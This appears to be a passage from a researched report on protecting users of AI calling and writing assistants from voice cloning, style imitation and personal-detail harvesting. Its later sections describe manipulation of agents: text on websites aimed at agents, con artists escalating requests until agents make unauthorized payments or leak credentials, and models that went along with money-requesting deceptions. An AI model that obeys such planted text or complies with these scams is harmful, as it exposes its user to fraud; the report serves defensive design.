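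*Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners judged 62% of genuine recordings, 58% of voice clones and 41% of generic synthetic voices to be human. So even an assistant that uses a generic voice to call a dentist's office can mislead the receptionist if it doesn't say it's an AI.

The listeners in these experiments were judging strangers' voices, and Maria's mother might do better with her daughter's. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, cite research showing that people remember familiar voices in detail and can notice small errors in melody, timing or accent. They also cite evidence that a familiar voice can persuade despite its flaws in an emotionally charged situation, which a fake kidnapper works hard to create.

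### Stock voice, clone or disguise

A builder can give the assistant a stock voice or a clone of the user's. When users speak on a call themselves, the software can alter their voice to hide who is talking, which researchers call voice anonymization. A typical system separates the words from the speaker's voice, replaces that voice with an artificial one and synthesizes the speech again.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a recurring research competition, tests how well systems anonymize speech. The organizers simulate an attacker who trains a speaker verifier on anonymized speech so that it can learn whatever traces of identity remain. A higher equal error rate for the attacker means better privacy. The rate is about 5% on unaltered speech, and 50% would mean the attacker was guessing. In the 2024 challenge, entrants also had to keep the words intelligible and the speaker's emotion recognizable.

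Hiding a speaker's identity conflicts with preserving emotion, as a Johns Hopkins University team found in *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024*. Converting the voice directly hid identity poorly, while synthesizing new speech from the text hid it better but lost more of the emotion. Randomly mixing the two methods raised the attacker's error rate above 40%, but software could then recognize the speaker's emotion only about 47% of the time, compared with roughly 71% in the original recordings.

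The emotion lost in anonymizing a voice hardly matters when someone is rescheduling a check-up. But an assistant that composes its own sentences doesn't need anonymization, because it can use a stock voice, which contains no trace of Maria's voice for an attacker to recover. Anonymization is useful when Maria takes over a call. It hides how she sounds, but not her name or her phrasing. She could instead type her reply and have the stock voice read it, which is slower but keeps her voice off the call.

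| Voice | What a recording contains | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | No trace of how the user sounds | Calls to businesses and strangers | A fake assistant can sound the same |
| Clone of the user's voice | A usable likeness | Users who have lost their speech, and perhaps chosen relatives | Everyone on the line gets a sample |
| User's own speech, altered | A disguised voice with some traces left | Moments when the user takes over | Less emotion, and a determined attacker may still identify the speaker |

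### What one call gives away

Suppose Maria's assistant calls the dentist using a clone of her voice and speaks for half of the three-minute call. The practice's recording then contains 90 seconds of the cloned voice, at least nine times the 5 to 10 seconds that Subramani and colleagues give for cloning a voice.

A cloner gets most of the benefit from the first ten seconds or so of speech, so the danger doesn't grow 18-fold. For the same reason, keeping calls short barely helps. At 150 words a minute, a 20-word introduction lasts eight seconds, so the assistant has supplied a workable sample by the time it has explained who it is and why it is calling.

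This assumes that someone can clone a voice from cloned speech. Direct evidence is scarce, but nothing in the method prevents it, because an encoder processes synthetic speech as readily as human speech. The clones that passed Hong and colleagues' verifier must also have kept much of what an encoder uses to recognize a speaker.

A clone made from the agent's cloned voice would probably sound a little less like the user, and a phone line would reduce the likeness slightly more. Jin and colleagues put cloned speech through six kinds of audio compression and a simulated phone line. All of them distorted the speech, and the phone line damaged its spectrum most. Background noise in the samples also led to worse clones from many models, and a second person talking over the speaker led to worse clones from all of them. These losses don't make a recorded clone safe, but a builder can measure the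 risk for a particular voice by cloning the assistant's output and scoring the copy against the user's real speech, a test that belongs in any audit of the agent.

Individuals can record calls too. Google's *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls* announces call recording for Pixel 6 and newer phones in every country where Google supports those phones. The phone plays a disclaimer by default, but the bicycle seller would still have the audio.

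### Three products

Google's Call for Me has many of the safeguards a cautious builder would want. Besides previewing what it will share and introducing itself as an AI, it states the user's name, discloses that it is recording, and won't share passwords, card details or health information, according to Blake. The user can listen in or tap a button to take over. When the user takes over, Gemini announces the change and leaves the call.

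Neither Blake nor Oberoi says which voice Gemini uses. Neither describes the user giving a voice sample during setup, so it is probably a stock voice. A builder who wants to copy the design should confirm this with Google.

If the user takes over a call from the agent, they lose some of this protection, because ten seconds of their real voice may be enough to clone it. A careful design would warn the user before connecting them, or let them type a reply instead.

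Call for Me also dials from the user's own number, so the business will normally see that number whether or not the errand requires it. On Maria's disclosure list, the dentist gets her number only if the receptionist asks. But showing the number can help, because a practice that recognizes it has some reason to believe that the assistant is hers, even though criminals can fake caller ID.

Truecaller's Personal Voice, introduced in 2024, answers incoming calls in a copy of the user's voice. The user records a sample in the app, and Microsoft's speech service builds the copy. Microsoft adds a watermark to the speech and limits the service to registered customers with approved uses. According to BGR's *Truecaller's AI Can Clone Your Voice And Answer Calls For You*, the assistant makes clear that it isn't the user. That is honest toward callers, but anyone who dials Maria's number could still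 collect a sample of her voice, whereas she chooses who hears it when her assistant places the call.

REALLY, a mobile carrier that runs on T-Mobile's network, was testing Clone in beta in May 2026. Clone learns the user's speaking style as well as their voice, answers calls, finds out what the caller wants and sends the user a summary, according to Android Authority's *This T-Mobile MVNO is building a voice clone to take your calls* (2026). The article doesn't say whether Clone tells callers that they are talking to software.

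The description of Clone includes a feature that keeps scammers on the line and counts the time they waste. If Clone does this in the user's voice, it gives long samples of that voice to the people most likely to misuse it. A stock voice would waste just as much of their time.

### Protective noise

A builder who has to use the user's voice may hope to make the recording useless to cloners. Protective noise is an attempt at this. Software adds a faint disturbance to the speech that pushes the encoder's embedding toward a different speaker, so that a clone made from the recording no longer matches the user. Xu states the aim as

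$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathrm{SV}\big(x_{\text{enr}},\, G(\mathrm{enc}(x+\Delta),\, c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(x+\Delta,\, x) \le H_{\text{limit}}$$

Here $x$ is the original speech, $\Delta$ is the noise, and $\mathrm{enc}$ is the cloner's encoder. $G$ is the synthesizer speaking text $c$, and $\mathrm{SV}$ is a verifier's score from comparing the clone with $x_{\text{enr}}$, the user's enrollment sample. $H$ estimates how much the noise changes what a listener hears. The best noise makes the clone score as low as possible without exceeding the limit on audible change.

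Xu's method uses masking, the ear's tendency to miss a quiet sound beside a louder one of similar pitch. It estimates how much noise would go unheard at each moment and frequency. It adjusts the noise over 80 rounds to move the embedding toward another person's, trimming any noise above the estimated limit after each round.

Xu tested this on 500 recordings of 100 speakers. Verifiers rejected between 43% and 99.6% of the resulting clones, depending on the cloner and the verifier. The conditions were favorable because Xu had tuned the noise against the encoder of the same cloner that made the copies, and a user won't know in advance which cloner an impersonator will use. The rejection rate averaged 71.5% for clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose workings Xu couldn't inspect.

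Three of Xu's four main cloners date from 2023. Jin and colleagues tested protective noise on more recent models, and the strongest methods made the clones sound less like the speaker for most of those models. Running the protected recordings through an ordinary noise-removal program restored little of the likeness. However, Fan and colleagues, in *De-AntiFake* (2025), built a cleaning method specifically to defeat such protection, and it worked better than general-purpose ones. Impersonators also benefit from waiting, because the dentist's recording keeps whatever noise it had on the day of the call while cloners and cleaning methods improve.

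It is also unclear whether the noise would survive a phone call. In one of Xu's tests, software reduced the protected recordings to 8 kHz, the sampling rate of a traditional phone line, and restored them before cloning. The verifier still rejected 96% of the clones, down from 99%. Real phone networks also compress speech and lose parts of it. Jin and colleagues tested compression only on finished clones, so they did not measure its effect on the noise.

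Speed is also a problem. Xu's method was far faster than its rivals, some of which took more than a minute per recording, but it still took one to four seconds on a data-center GPU. A receptionist would soon hang up on an assistant that paused that long before each sentence.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in synthetic speech that a matching detector can find. It can help a bank or an investigator with the detector recognize a recording as synthetic, but it doesn't stop anyone from cloning the voice.

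It may have some value even then. Xu notes that these patterns tend to survive cloning, so a copy of the assistant's voice might be detectable by the assistant's watermark. But Wen and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, tested nine watermarking methods and found none that withstood every distortion they tried. An impersonator who starts from one of Maria's own videos also has no watermark to remove.

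Gerstner explores a different check, on who is operating a clone. When someone speaks through voice-conversion software, some of their own mannerisms carry over. TitaNet normally relies more on how the voice sounds, but after further training it began to distinguish a clone's owner from other people speaking through it. The results are preliminary. The check also doesn't suit an AI agent, because no person supplies the mannerisms, and Maria's legitimate assistant would seem as unlike her as an impostor would.

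### When a personal voice is worth the risk

For someone who has lost their speech to illness or surgery, a voice clone made from old recordings may be the closest thing to speaking for themselves. A stock voice would protect them better, but the builder should let them decide whether to accept the risk of using a clone. The builder can reduce that risk by deleting call recordings quickly and not using the cloned voice with unknown callers.

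Fraud detection can cause problems for people who speak through assistive voices. Gerstner's tests of real and synthetic speech set these voices aside as an edge case. A bank that treated all synthetic speech as fraud would need to offer these customers another way to prove who they are, or it would lock them out.

Some users might want their agent to speak in their own voice so that relatives recognize it and feel at ease. There is little evidence that this works. Kuch and colleagues asked 17 students to rate their lecturer from memory, and then to rate a virtual character that spoke once in a clone of the lecturer's voice and once in a clone of a stranger's. The students' ratings of the character's likability and agreeableness were closer to their ratings of the lecturer when the character used the lecturer's voice.

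A second study, with 65 followers of two social media creators, reproduced neither effect. Ratings of trust didn't change significantly. Only the ratings of extraversion moved closer, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several traits at once. However, the character's stiff animated face bothered many participants. A phone call has no face, so a familiar voice could well have a stronger effect there than it did in these studies.

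If it does, that is also a reason not to use one. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people tend to lower their defenses when a voice sounds like someone they know. An assistant that phones Maria's mother in Maria's voice would use this tendency, as a scammer would. Such calls would also get her mother used to hearing a synthetic version of Maria's voice on the phone. If Gemini does start calling friends and family, as the code that Schenck and AssembleDebug found suggests it may, a stock voice would be safer there too.

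A user who insists on a personal voice can restrict it to calls with a short list of relatives and use a stock voice for everyone else. The assistant should pick the voice based on the number it is dialing. On incoming calls it should start in the stock voice, because caller ID is easy to fake.

### Saying that a machine is calling

The law in this area is still patchy. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile or home phone, and they must state at the start who is responsible for the call. The consent rule matters more when an agent calls the bicycle seller's mobile than when it calls the dentist's office line. The ruling doesn't require callers to say the voice is synthetic. Some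 states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it.

The European Union requires more. Since August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' experiment mistook 41% of generic synthetic voices for human ones, so a builder would be unwise to rely on that exception. The simplest policy is to disclose the AI at the start of every call, in every country.

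When an agent uses a clone of its user Maria's voice to tell a receptionist that it isn't Maria, the announcement is confusing because it sounds like her. A busy receptionist may remember the voice rather than the words. A stock voice avoids this conflict.

The announcement doesn't prove whose assistant is calling, though. The assistant can invite the receptionist to check by calling back on the number already in Maria's file. It shouldn't suggest a number itself, because a fake assistant would do the same.

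### Family code words

Relatives need a way to check who is calling even when the voice sounds right. Hyun recommends that they agree on a code word that only they know. If a caller who sounds like Maria can't give it, her mother should hang up and phone Maria on her usual number.

A code word is harder to use than it sounds. In the Del Mastro case, the man on the line ordered the mother not to speak, and the supposed daughter was on the phone only briefly. A parent in that position has to remember to ask for the code word, then hold firm when the caller claims the daughter can't talk. Calling the daughter directly is a useful second check, and in this case it finally exposed the fraud.

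An AI assistant can also expose the family's code word. If Maria texts the word to her mother, an assistant with access to her messages can read it, and so can anyone who extracts information from the assistant. The family should agree on the word in person and keep it out of email, notes and calendars. If the assistant does come across it, the word belongs in the "never" class with one-time codes.

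The assistant shouldn't use the code word to prove its identity either, since a single call would put the word into a recording and a transcript. It can deliver messages to Maria's mother in its stock voice and ask for nothing in return. If her mother doubts a message, she can call Maria.

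## Writing for the user without reproducing their style

Using a stock voice on calls doesn't protect Maria's writing style in email. When her assistant writes to her landlord or the bicycle seller, the message may show how she writes, and the recipient can keep it. The sensible default, similar to the one for calls, is for the assistant to write to strangers in a neutral style that many users share, and to use Maria's own style only with people who already have plenty of her writing. The case for this default is less clear than it is for voices, because software imitates writing less reliably than it clones speech.

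### What stylometry measures

Stylometry measures writing habits, often to work out who wrote a text. It relies largely on habits that writers seldom think about. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a fairly typical set of features: vocabulary (how many different words a text has, how long its words are, how many appear only once), sentence structure (sentence length, punctuation, the number of common words such as "the"), reading difficulty and tone. In its tests on news articles, vocabulary and sentence structure identified authors better than reading difficulty or tone, which vary little from one journalist to another.

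Set phrases matter too. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes one method that looks for runs of nine characters that recur in a person's texts. Some methods first replace nouns, verbs and other topic words with grammatical labels, so that two people don't look alike just because they both write about boilers.

People imitated each other's writing long before AI. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie while they were traveling the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

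### One verification decision

Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Many current systems use a style model, a neural network that turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers. Developers train the model on texts by many people until it gives similar vectors to texts by the same person, much as a speaker verifier gives similar voiceprints to recordings of one speaker. These systems usually compare two vectors by their cosine distance, $d = 1 - s$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity that speaker verifiers use to compare voiceprints.

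A simplified style vector could have only two numbers, the semicolons and exclamation marks per 1,000 words. Two of Maria's emails score (6, 2) and (5, 2), and one of her sister's scores (1, 7). The cosine distance between Maria's two emails is 0.002, while the distance between her first email and her sister's is 0.55. Real style vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers have no such plain meaning, but the distance is calculated the same way.

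*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people to find out what counts as a small distance. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart, and two by different people were 0.3713 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.2648.

Suppose an investigator compares a review that Maria signed with an unsigned one and gets a distance of 0.23. That is below the 0.2648 threshold, so the investigator concludes that Maria wrote both. If an AI imitation of Maria scored 0.30, the investigator would conclude that someone else wrote it, even though it is closer to her writing than the average stranger's review is.

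The verdict at 0.23 could still be wrong. The distances for the two groups overlap, and judging by the published averages and spread, using the threshold would misclassify roughly one pair in ten. If the investigator compared the unsigned review with reviews by 1,000 strangers, about 100 of them might wrongly count as matches. The threshold also applies only to that style model and to similar texts. A three-line message to a bicycle seller contains much less evidence of style than a 700-word review.

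### Recognizing the user in an unsigned text

Someone with samples of Maria's writing could use them to identify her as the author of an unsigned text, or to write new messages as her. For example, if she posts an anonymous complaint about the state of her building, each email her assistant sends the landlord in her style gives him another sample to compare with the post.

Zhang and Zhang built an AI agent that measures the features of an unsigned news article and uses a language model to compare them with a suspected author's other work. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its identifications that were right with the share of the suspects' articles it found, and has a maximum of 1. With one suspect, the agent scored 0.827 when it had 500 of that person's articles and 0.674 when it had ten. When it had to pick the author from ten suspects, its score fell to 0.363, even with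 500 articles from each.

The agent did much worse without a list of candidate authors to start from. When it could search a database of known authors, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time, and the correct author was among its top three guesses 15.6% of the time. Without the database, it never succeeded.

The landlord would have an easier task than that, since only his tenants are likely to complain about the building. But he has just a handful of emails from each tenant, and the agent's results with ten articles suggest that these would give him a hunch at best. The danger is greater for someone who publishes a lot under their own name.

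Zhang and Zhang also tested rewriting as a defense. When a language model paraphrased the articles, the score for one suspect fell only from 0.827 to 0.762. When the model also received advice on which habits had identified the author, the score fell to 0.561, close to guessing. If Maria types a draft and her assistant merely rephrases it, much of her style will probably remain. Taking the facts from her draft and writing a new message would be safer.

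### How well a model imitates a few samples

The other danger is that someone uses Maria's messages to write as her. Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six language models could imitate a person's writing. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. A landlord who received a 150-word email from Maria every month would have that much of her writing after 14 months.

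The researchers repeated this for 100 reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations came within the 0.2648 threshold 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Imitations by DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never did.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. In the 200 reviews it wrote from the simpler of two prompts, 743 sentences exactly matched the samples. When the researchers compared two sets of genuine reviews by each of the same people, they found only 58 exact matches. The second prompt told the models not to copy, but Gemini's reviews still contained 690 copied sentences.

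For five of the six models, people who wrote consistently were easier to imitate. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent writers from their pool, so an average person may be harder to imitate than these figures suggest. But the study used models available in January 2026, and newer ones may be better at imitation.

### Why the studies disagree

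Other experiments have produced very different success rates, some of them much higher. They also set the models different tasks:

- Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of other people, whose emails, text messages or tweets it had seen.
- Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models five samples by each of 400 writers. The models also got a summary of another text by the same writer and had to write it out in full.
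- Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, used freely available models in more elaborate attacks on a single verifier.
- Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase a tweet for each of 250 Twitter users after reading the user's earlier tweets.

| Study | What the model wrote | What judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
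| Gupta and Ishihara | A review of a new kind of product | One style model | 32.5% passed for Gemini 3 Pro, 0% to 2.5% for the others |
| Zeng and Nini | Another person's text, rewritten | Six verification methods | Most failed |
| Wang and colleagues | The writer's own text, rebuilt from a summary | Verifiers trained for the study | About 96% of emails passed, 50% to 66% of forum posts, 17% to 21% of blog posts |
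| Alperin and colleagues | Another person's text, rewritten | One verifier | Up to 78% passed |
| Arefin and Hammad | A tweet, paraphrased | Two language models | Judges preferred the imitation to the real tweet 49.7% of the time |

The sharpest contradiction is about email. Zeng and Nini tested GPT-4o using messages from the energy company Enron, as did Wang and colleagues. The model mostly failed in one study but passed 96% of the time in the other.

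Much of the gap probably comes from subject matter. Wang and colleagues gave the model a summary of an email, and their verifiers compared the imitation with that same email, so both texts were about the same thing. Even imitations written without any samples passed about 85% of the time. Zeng and Nini took the content from a different person's email and hid topic words from three of their six methods.

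Another of Wang and colleagues' tests better shows what the samples add. Software picked the five people, out of 150 Enron employees, most likely to have written an imitated email. The imitated person was among those five about 28% of the time when the model had seen no samples, and about 60% of the time when it had seen five samples. So a few emails help an imitator, but much less than the 96% figure suggests.

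Both studies also found email easier to imitate than more casual writing, and much of what an assistant writes is email. Zeng and Nini's version of the Enron messages had no signatures or routine greetings, so their results don't cover the parts of an email that are easiest to copy.

Zeng and Nini suggest that the failures occurred because people repeat their favorite words and phrases, whereas GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the person they imitated. Some methods rejected these imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, perhaps because the methods were partly detecting machine writing. That wouldn't help identify an impersonator if Maria's own assistant wrote her legitimate emails.

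The 78% reported by Alperin and colleagues is the highest success rate among several attacks tested on 250-word extracts of fan fiction. Other attacks in the same study hid an author's identity from the verifier in up to 92% of cases. These figures show that a determined attacker can get past a particular verifier, but not that the same texts would get past other verifiers or a person who knows the author.

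Arefin and Hammad instead asked their judges which text seemed more personal to the user, not whether the user had written it. Paraphrasing a tweet also requires less invention than writing a whole review. The overall split was nearly even, 49.7% to 50.3%, but the judges often disagreed. GPT-4.1 chose the imitation 57% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 43%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. The near-even split may therefore reflect unreliable judges as much as convincing imitations.

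### What acquaintances notice

Maria's colleagues don't run verification software on their email, so the main question is whether an imitation fools people who know her. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IMPersona* with 114 participants and 12 people who had agreed to be imitated. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person, then judged which it was.

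The most successful model, a small open one that the researchers had fine-tuned on a person's message history, passed as that person in 44% of its chats. The real people passed in only 71% of theirs, because participants knew that some chats were with machines and sometimes suspected a friend. Models given only a short chat excerpt and facts about the person's life passed at most 25% of the time.

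Participants who often texted the person being imitated were better at spotting the imitation. Closeness to that person made no significant difference, and even siblings struggled if they seldom texted each other. Maria's mother may therefore be easier to fool by text than a colleague who messages Maria every day.

The experiment also helps show whether style adds anything once an impersonator knows the right facts, which the FBI's fraud figures leave open. The best model could look up facts from the person's old messages. Without that ability it still passed 42% of the time, so most of its success came from how it wrote. But many of the chats were about topics like whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where personal facts hardly matter. The participants were also looking for signs of a machine, unlike a busy colleague who reads one plausible email about an invoice.

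Participants did well when they asked about the day's news or where the other person was just then. A model that can search the web could now answer questions about the news. Asking outright whether the other party was an AI didn't work. People also can't rely on a model to refuse the job, because all the models Shi and colleagues tested eventually went along with scenarios that involved asking for money under false pretenses.

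The number of messages made a large difference. A model fine-tuned on 500 examples did only about as well as the best model without fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned on longer histories did better. Maria's assistant might have 500 of her messages, which the bicycle seller never will. The assistant's stored samples are therefore much more useful to an impersonator than any single email it sends.

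### Neutral style for strangers

When the assistant writes to someone new, the builder can withhold Maria's writing from the model. The model then writes the message in its own usual style from the facts on the disclosure list. Like a stock voice, the message contains no trace of Maria's style for anyone to recover.

A message written this way does show that a machine wrote it. Gupta and Ishihara trained software to tell whether a review came from a person or from one of the six models in their study, and it was right about 87% of the time. A recipient might learn which company's model Maria uses, but that does little to identify her.

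Gupta and Ishihara suggest that varying a text's style may hide its author better than making it generic. This applies to disguising text that a person wrote. It matters less for a message the assistant composes from scratch, because such a message has no author's habits to hide.

Arefin and Hammad's experiment gives some idea of how much of a user's voice is lost in neutral prose. In its second half, they had Claude rewrite each user's old tweets in formal prose, without slang, ages, cultural references or personal details, and then imitate the user from the rewritten version. The judges preferred this imitation to the real tweet only 13.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% when the imitation was based on the original tweets. Fifteen postgraduate students also compared one pair of each kind. Five thought the imitation based on the original tweets sounded more like the person than the real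 reply did, but none thought so of the imitation based on the neutral versions.

The paper's judges also found that 94.8% of the rewritten tweet histories kept their meaning. They didn't check whether the new messages, which are what an assistant would send, kept their meaning too. Details of users' personal lives remained in 48.4% of the rewritten histories, so an assistant that writes in a neutral style still needs a disclosure list.

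Arefin and Hammad also didn't try to re-identify the users, before or after the rewriting. The drop to 13.0% therefore shows that the imitations sounded less like the users, but it doesn't show that the users had become hard to identify. Zhang and Zhang's tests of rewriting are better evidence on that point, but they used news articles, which are longer and more formal than an assistant's messages.

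The main drawback for Maria is that her messages will sound impersonal. The bicycle seller may like machine-written prose less and hold out for a higher price, though none of these studies measured how recipients respond. A fake assistant can use the same style, just as it can use the same stock voice, so the recipient needs another way to check who sent the message.

### Personal style for people who already have it

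Maria's landlord already has five years of her emails, so one more in her style would barely help him, or anyone who breaks into his mailbox, to impersonate her. The assistant can write to people like him in her style if she wants it to.

Making every message neutral also creates a security risk. If all of Maria's emails sound machine-written, her colleagues can't recognize her by her style, and an impersonator can match her emails without having seen any. Shi and colleagues' finding about frequent texters suggests that familiarity with someone's writing gives people some protection, which they would gradually lose if every message were neutral.

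The assistant needs a rule for deciding which recipients get messages in Maria's style. It could use her style with an address once she has written, say, 20 messages to it herself, though that number is arbitrary. The assistant should leave its own messages out of the count, or everyone it writes to often enough would eventually qualify. It should also check every recipient. If the landlord copies in a plumber who has never heard from Maria, the reply should be in a neutral style.

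This choice has its own drawbacks. Each message adds to what a thief would find in the landlord's mailbox, and the assistant has to look through Maria's sent mail to make the count, though it can limit that intrusion by storing only the totals. The larger problem is that a message in her style implies she wrote it. A closing line saying that her assistant wrote it would correct that impression but lose some of the warmth the style was meant to provide.

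Even with such a line, people who regularly get machine-written messages in Maria's style may come to accept imitations of her as normal. If she needs to ask a relative for money or a colleague to change a payment, she should contact them herself.

### No sentences from old messages

An assistant with access to Maria's old emails may reuse whole sentences from them, as Gemini did with the reviews. This imitates her style most closely, but it can also disclose facts about her. Suppose Maria told a previous landlord, "I can't manage without heating after my operation." If the assistant reuses that sentence in its email about the boiler, it reveals a health detail that her disclosure list rules out.

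Telling the model not to copy may not be enough. In Gupta and Ishihara's tests, the instruction cut GPT-5.2 Pro's copied sentences from 13 to 1 and Grok's from 38 to 2, but it barely affected Gemini. It is safer to have separate software compare each draft with the stored samples before the assistant sends it. The software should also check for near-copies, since Gemini sometimes changed little more than a product's name.

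The comparison will raise false alarms, because people repeat themselves too. "Thanks for getting back to me" is too common to identify anyone. A builder can exempt such phrases and have the assistant rewrite anything else that shares, say, eight words in a row with an old message. Maria loses some of her favorite expressions this way, and each draft takes slightly longer.

### Keeping the samples away from the counterparty

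If the assistant writes in Maria's style at all, it has to keep some samples of her writing, but it may not need many. Wang and colleagues gave three models two to ten samples and found that the number made very little difference to how well the models matched the writer. A builder can therefore store a few messages that Maria has chosen and leave the rest of her mailbox alone. She should pick messages without sensitive facts, and the software should remove any quoted text, since somebody else wrote it.

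Judging by Shi and colleagues' results, a model fine-tuned on Maria's messages would probably imitate her style more closely. It would also be a copy of her style that someone could steal. When the recipient is a stranger, a builder can leave her writing samples out of a prompt, but can't as easily remove her style from a fine-tuned model and would need a second model for neutral messages. For most users, the closer imitation isn't worth the added risk.

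The assistant should not have access to the user's writing samples when it deals with a stranger. If the model that answers the bicycle seller can see Maria's old emails, he might persuade it to quote them or to write something "the way she would". A model that never received the emails can't quote them. The builder then has to maintain two ways of drafting messages, one with the samples and a neutral one without them, and a mistake in choosing between them could expose the samples. When the assistant can't tell whether it knows the recipient, it should use the neutral one.

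Even without samples, the assistant may pick up Maria's style from her instructions. If she types "tell him 80 max; he can take it or leave it!!", it might pass on her wording along with her price. It should reduce the instruction to its content, an offer of 80, before drafting the message. Builders can check whether this works by using a style model to measure how close the drafts are to Maria's own writing. They can also use that score as a penalty in training or in an audit. A single short message gives the style model little to measure, so it is better to score several messages together.

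## Handling questions meant to collect personal details

The defaults for facts, voice and style limit what Maria's assistant shares without being asked. Counterparties can still ask for more, and a few will do so in order to impersonate her. Their questions may be identical to honest ones, since someone pretending to be a dentist's receptionist can ask for her date of birth and explain why it's needed, just as the real receptionist would. The assistant therefore needs a procedure that protects Maria even when it misjudges who is asking.

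Impersonators can seek personal details from an agent in several ways. They can give a plausible reason for a question, or ask for so little at a time that no single answer seems to matter. They can claim to have authority or say that Maria has already agreed. They can put the request on a website, as an ordinary form field or as text aimed at any agent that reads the page. A seller can ask questions while bargaining, when some curiosity about the buyer seems normal.

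### What the answers are worth

The name of Maria's colleague or the date of her check-up can make a deceptive message more believable. An assistant might treat such facts as harmless because they won't get anyone into her bank account.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) measured how 180 working adults in the United States responded to phishing emails containing different amounts of personal detail. Participants supplied facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's name and a project the two shared. Participants knew the emails were fake and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

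They said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the first level, about 36% at the second and third, and 43.0% at the fourth. Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first, so knowing someone's colleagues and projects may help an impersonator more than knowing their job title. In Maria's case, the comparable details are her landlord's name and her broken boiler.

The details had to be right, though. A third of the comments about how well an email fitted the participant's work were negative, often because a detail was wrong or vague. An assistant that corrects a stranger's wrong guess about Maria therefore helps him.

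Impersonators can also use public posts, without an assistant's help. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), five language models wrote 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Ten to 15 posts per person supplied most of the useful information, and an email typically used only one or two real details. Other language models scored the emails, and two people checked 150 of them, agreeing with 97.75% of the models' labels. Nobody sent the emails to the 200 people. In a separate survey, 70 participants rated how suspicious a sample of the emails seemed, but they were reading messages meant for strangers.

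Two other studies recorded actual clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested 101 people and found that personalized emails written by AI did as well as those written by human experts. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran an experiment with 7,700 participants, using each person's email address to search for personal information.

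| Study | Who judged | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues | 180 people | Stated intention to click | 31.9% with least detail, 43.0% with most |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, main test | Language models | Emails that counted as personalized | 75% to 92%, against 8.6% of real targeted phishing |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, survey | 70 people | Suspicion, from 1 to 5 | 2.75, against 4.44 for real targeted phishing |
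| *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* | 101 people | Clicks | 54%, against 12% in a control group |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,700 people | Clicks | About 2.7 times the rate for traditional phishing |

The click studies are the best evidence that personalized deception works, because they measured what people did. They also suggest that public information is often enough to personalize a deception, though an assistant's answers can include details that people seldom put online, such as the name of their dentist.

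### Small requests and unchecked claims

Asking for one small thing at a time works partly because agents tend to judge each request separately. He, Han and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SEA*, using a simulated environment with more than 30 apps and 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-5.4 played a con artist who could reach the agent only through ordinary messages, and it often asked for a trivial sum before working up to thousands. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorized payment or leaked credentials, so the results don't measure how often agents gave away everyday facts.

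In the Chinese tests of 11 models, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the English tests, which didn't include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. On average, the models checked only about 14.5% of the claims they should have checked, even though in the easier tasks they could have contacted a relative who would have denied the story.

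Attacks succeeded far more often in tasks that kept the agent from reliably checking the attacker's claims. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered in the relative's place and confirmed the lie. He and colleagues conclude that being able to check is the main defense. That is plausible, but in the tasks without reliable checks the attacker also knew much more about the user, including purchases and medical records, so some of the increase may come from the extra details.

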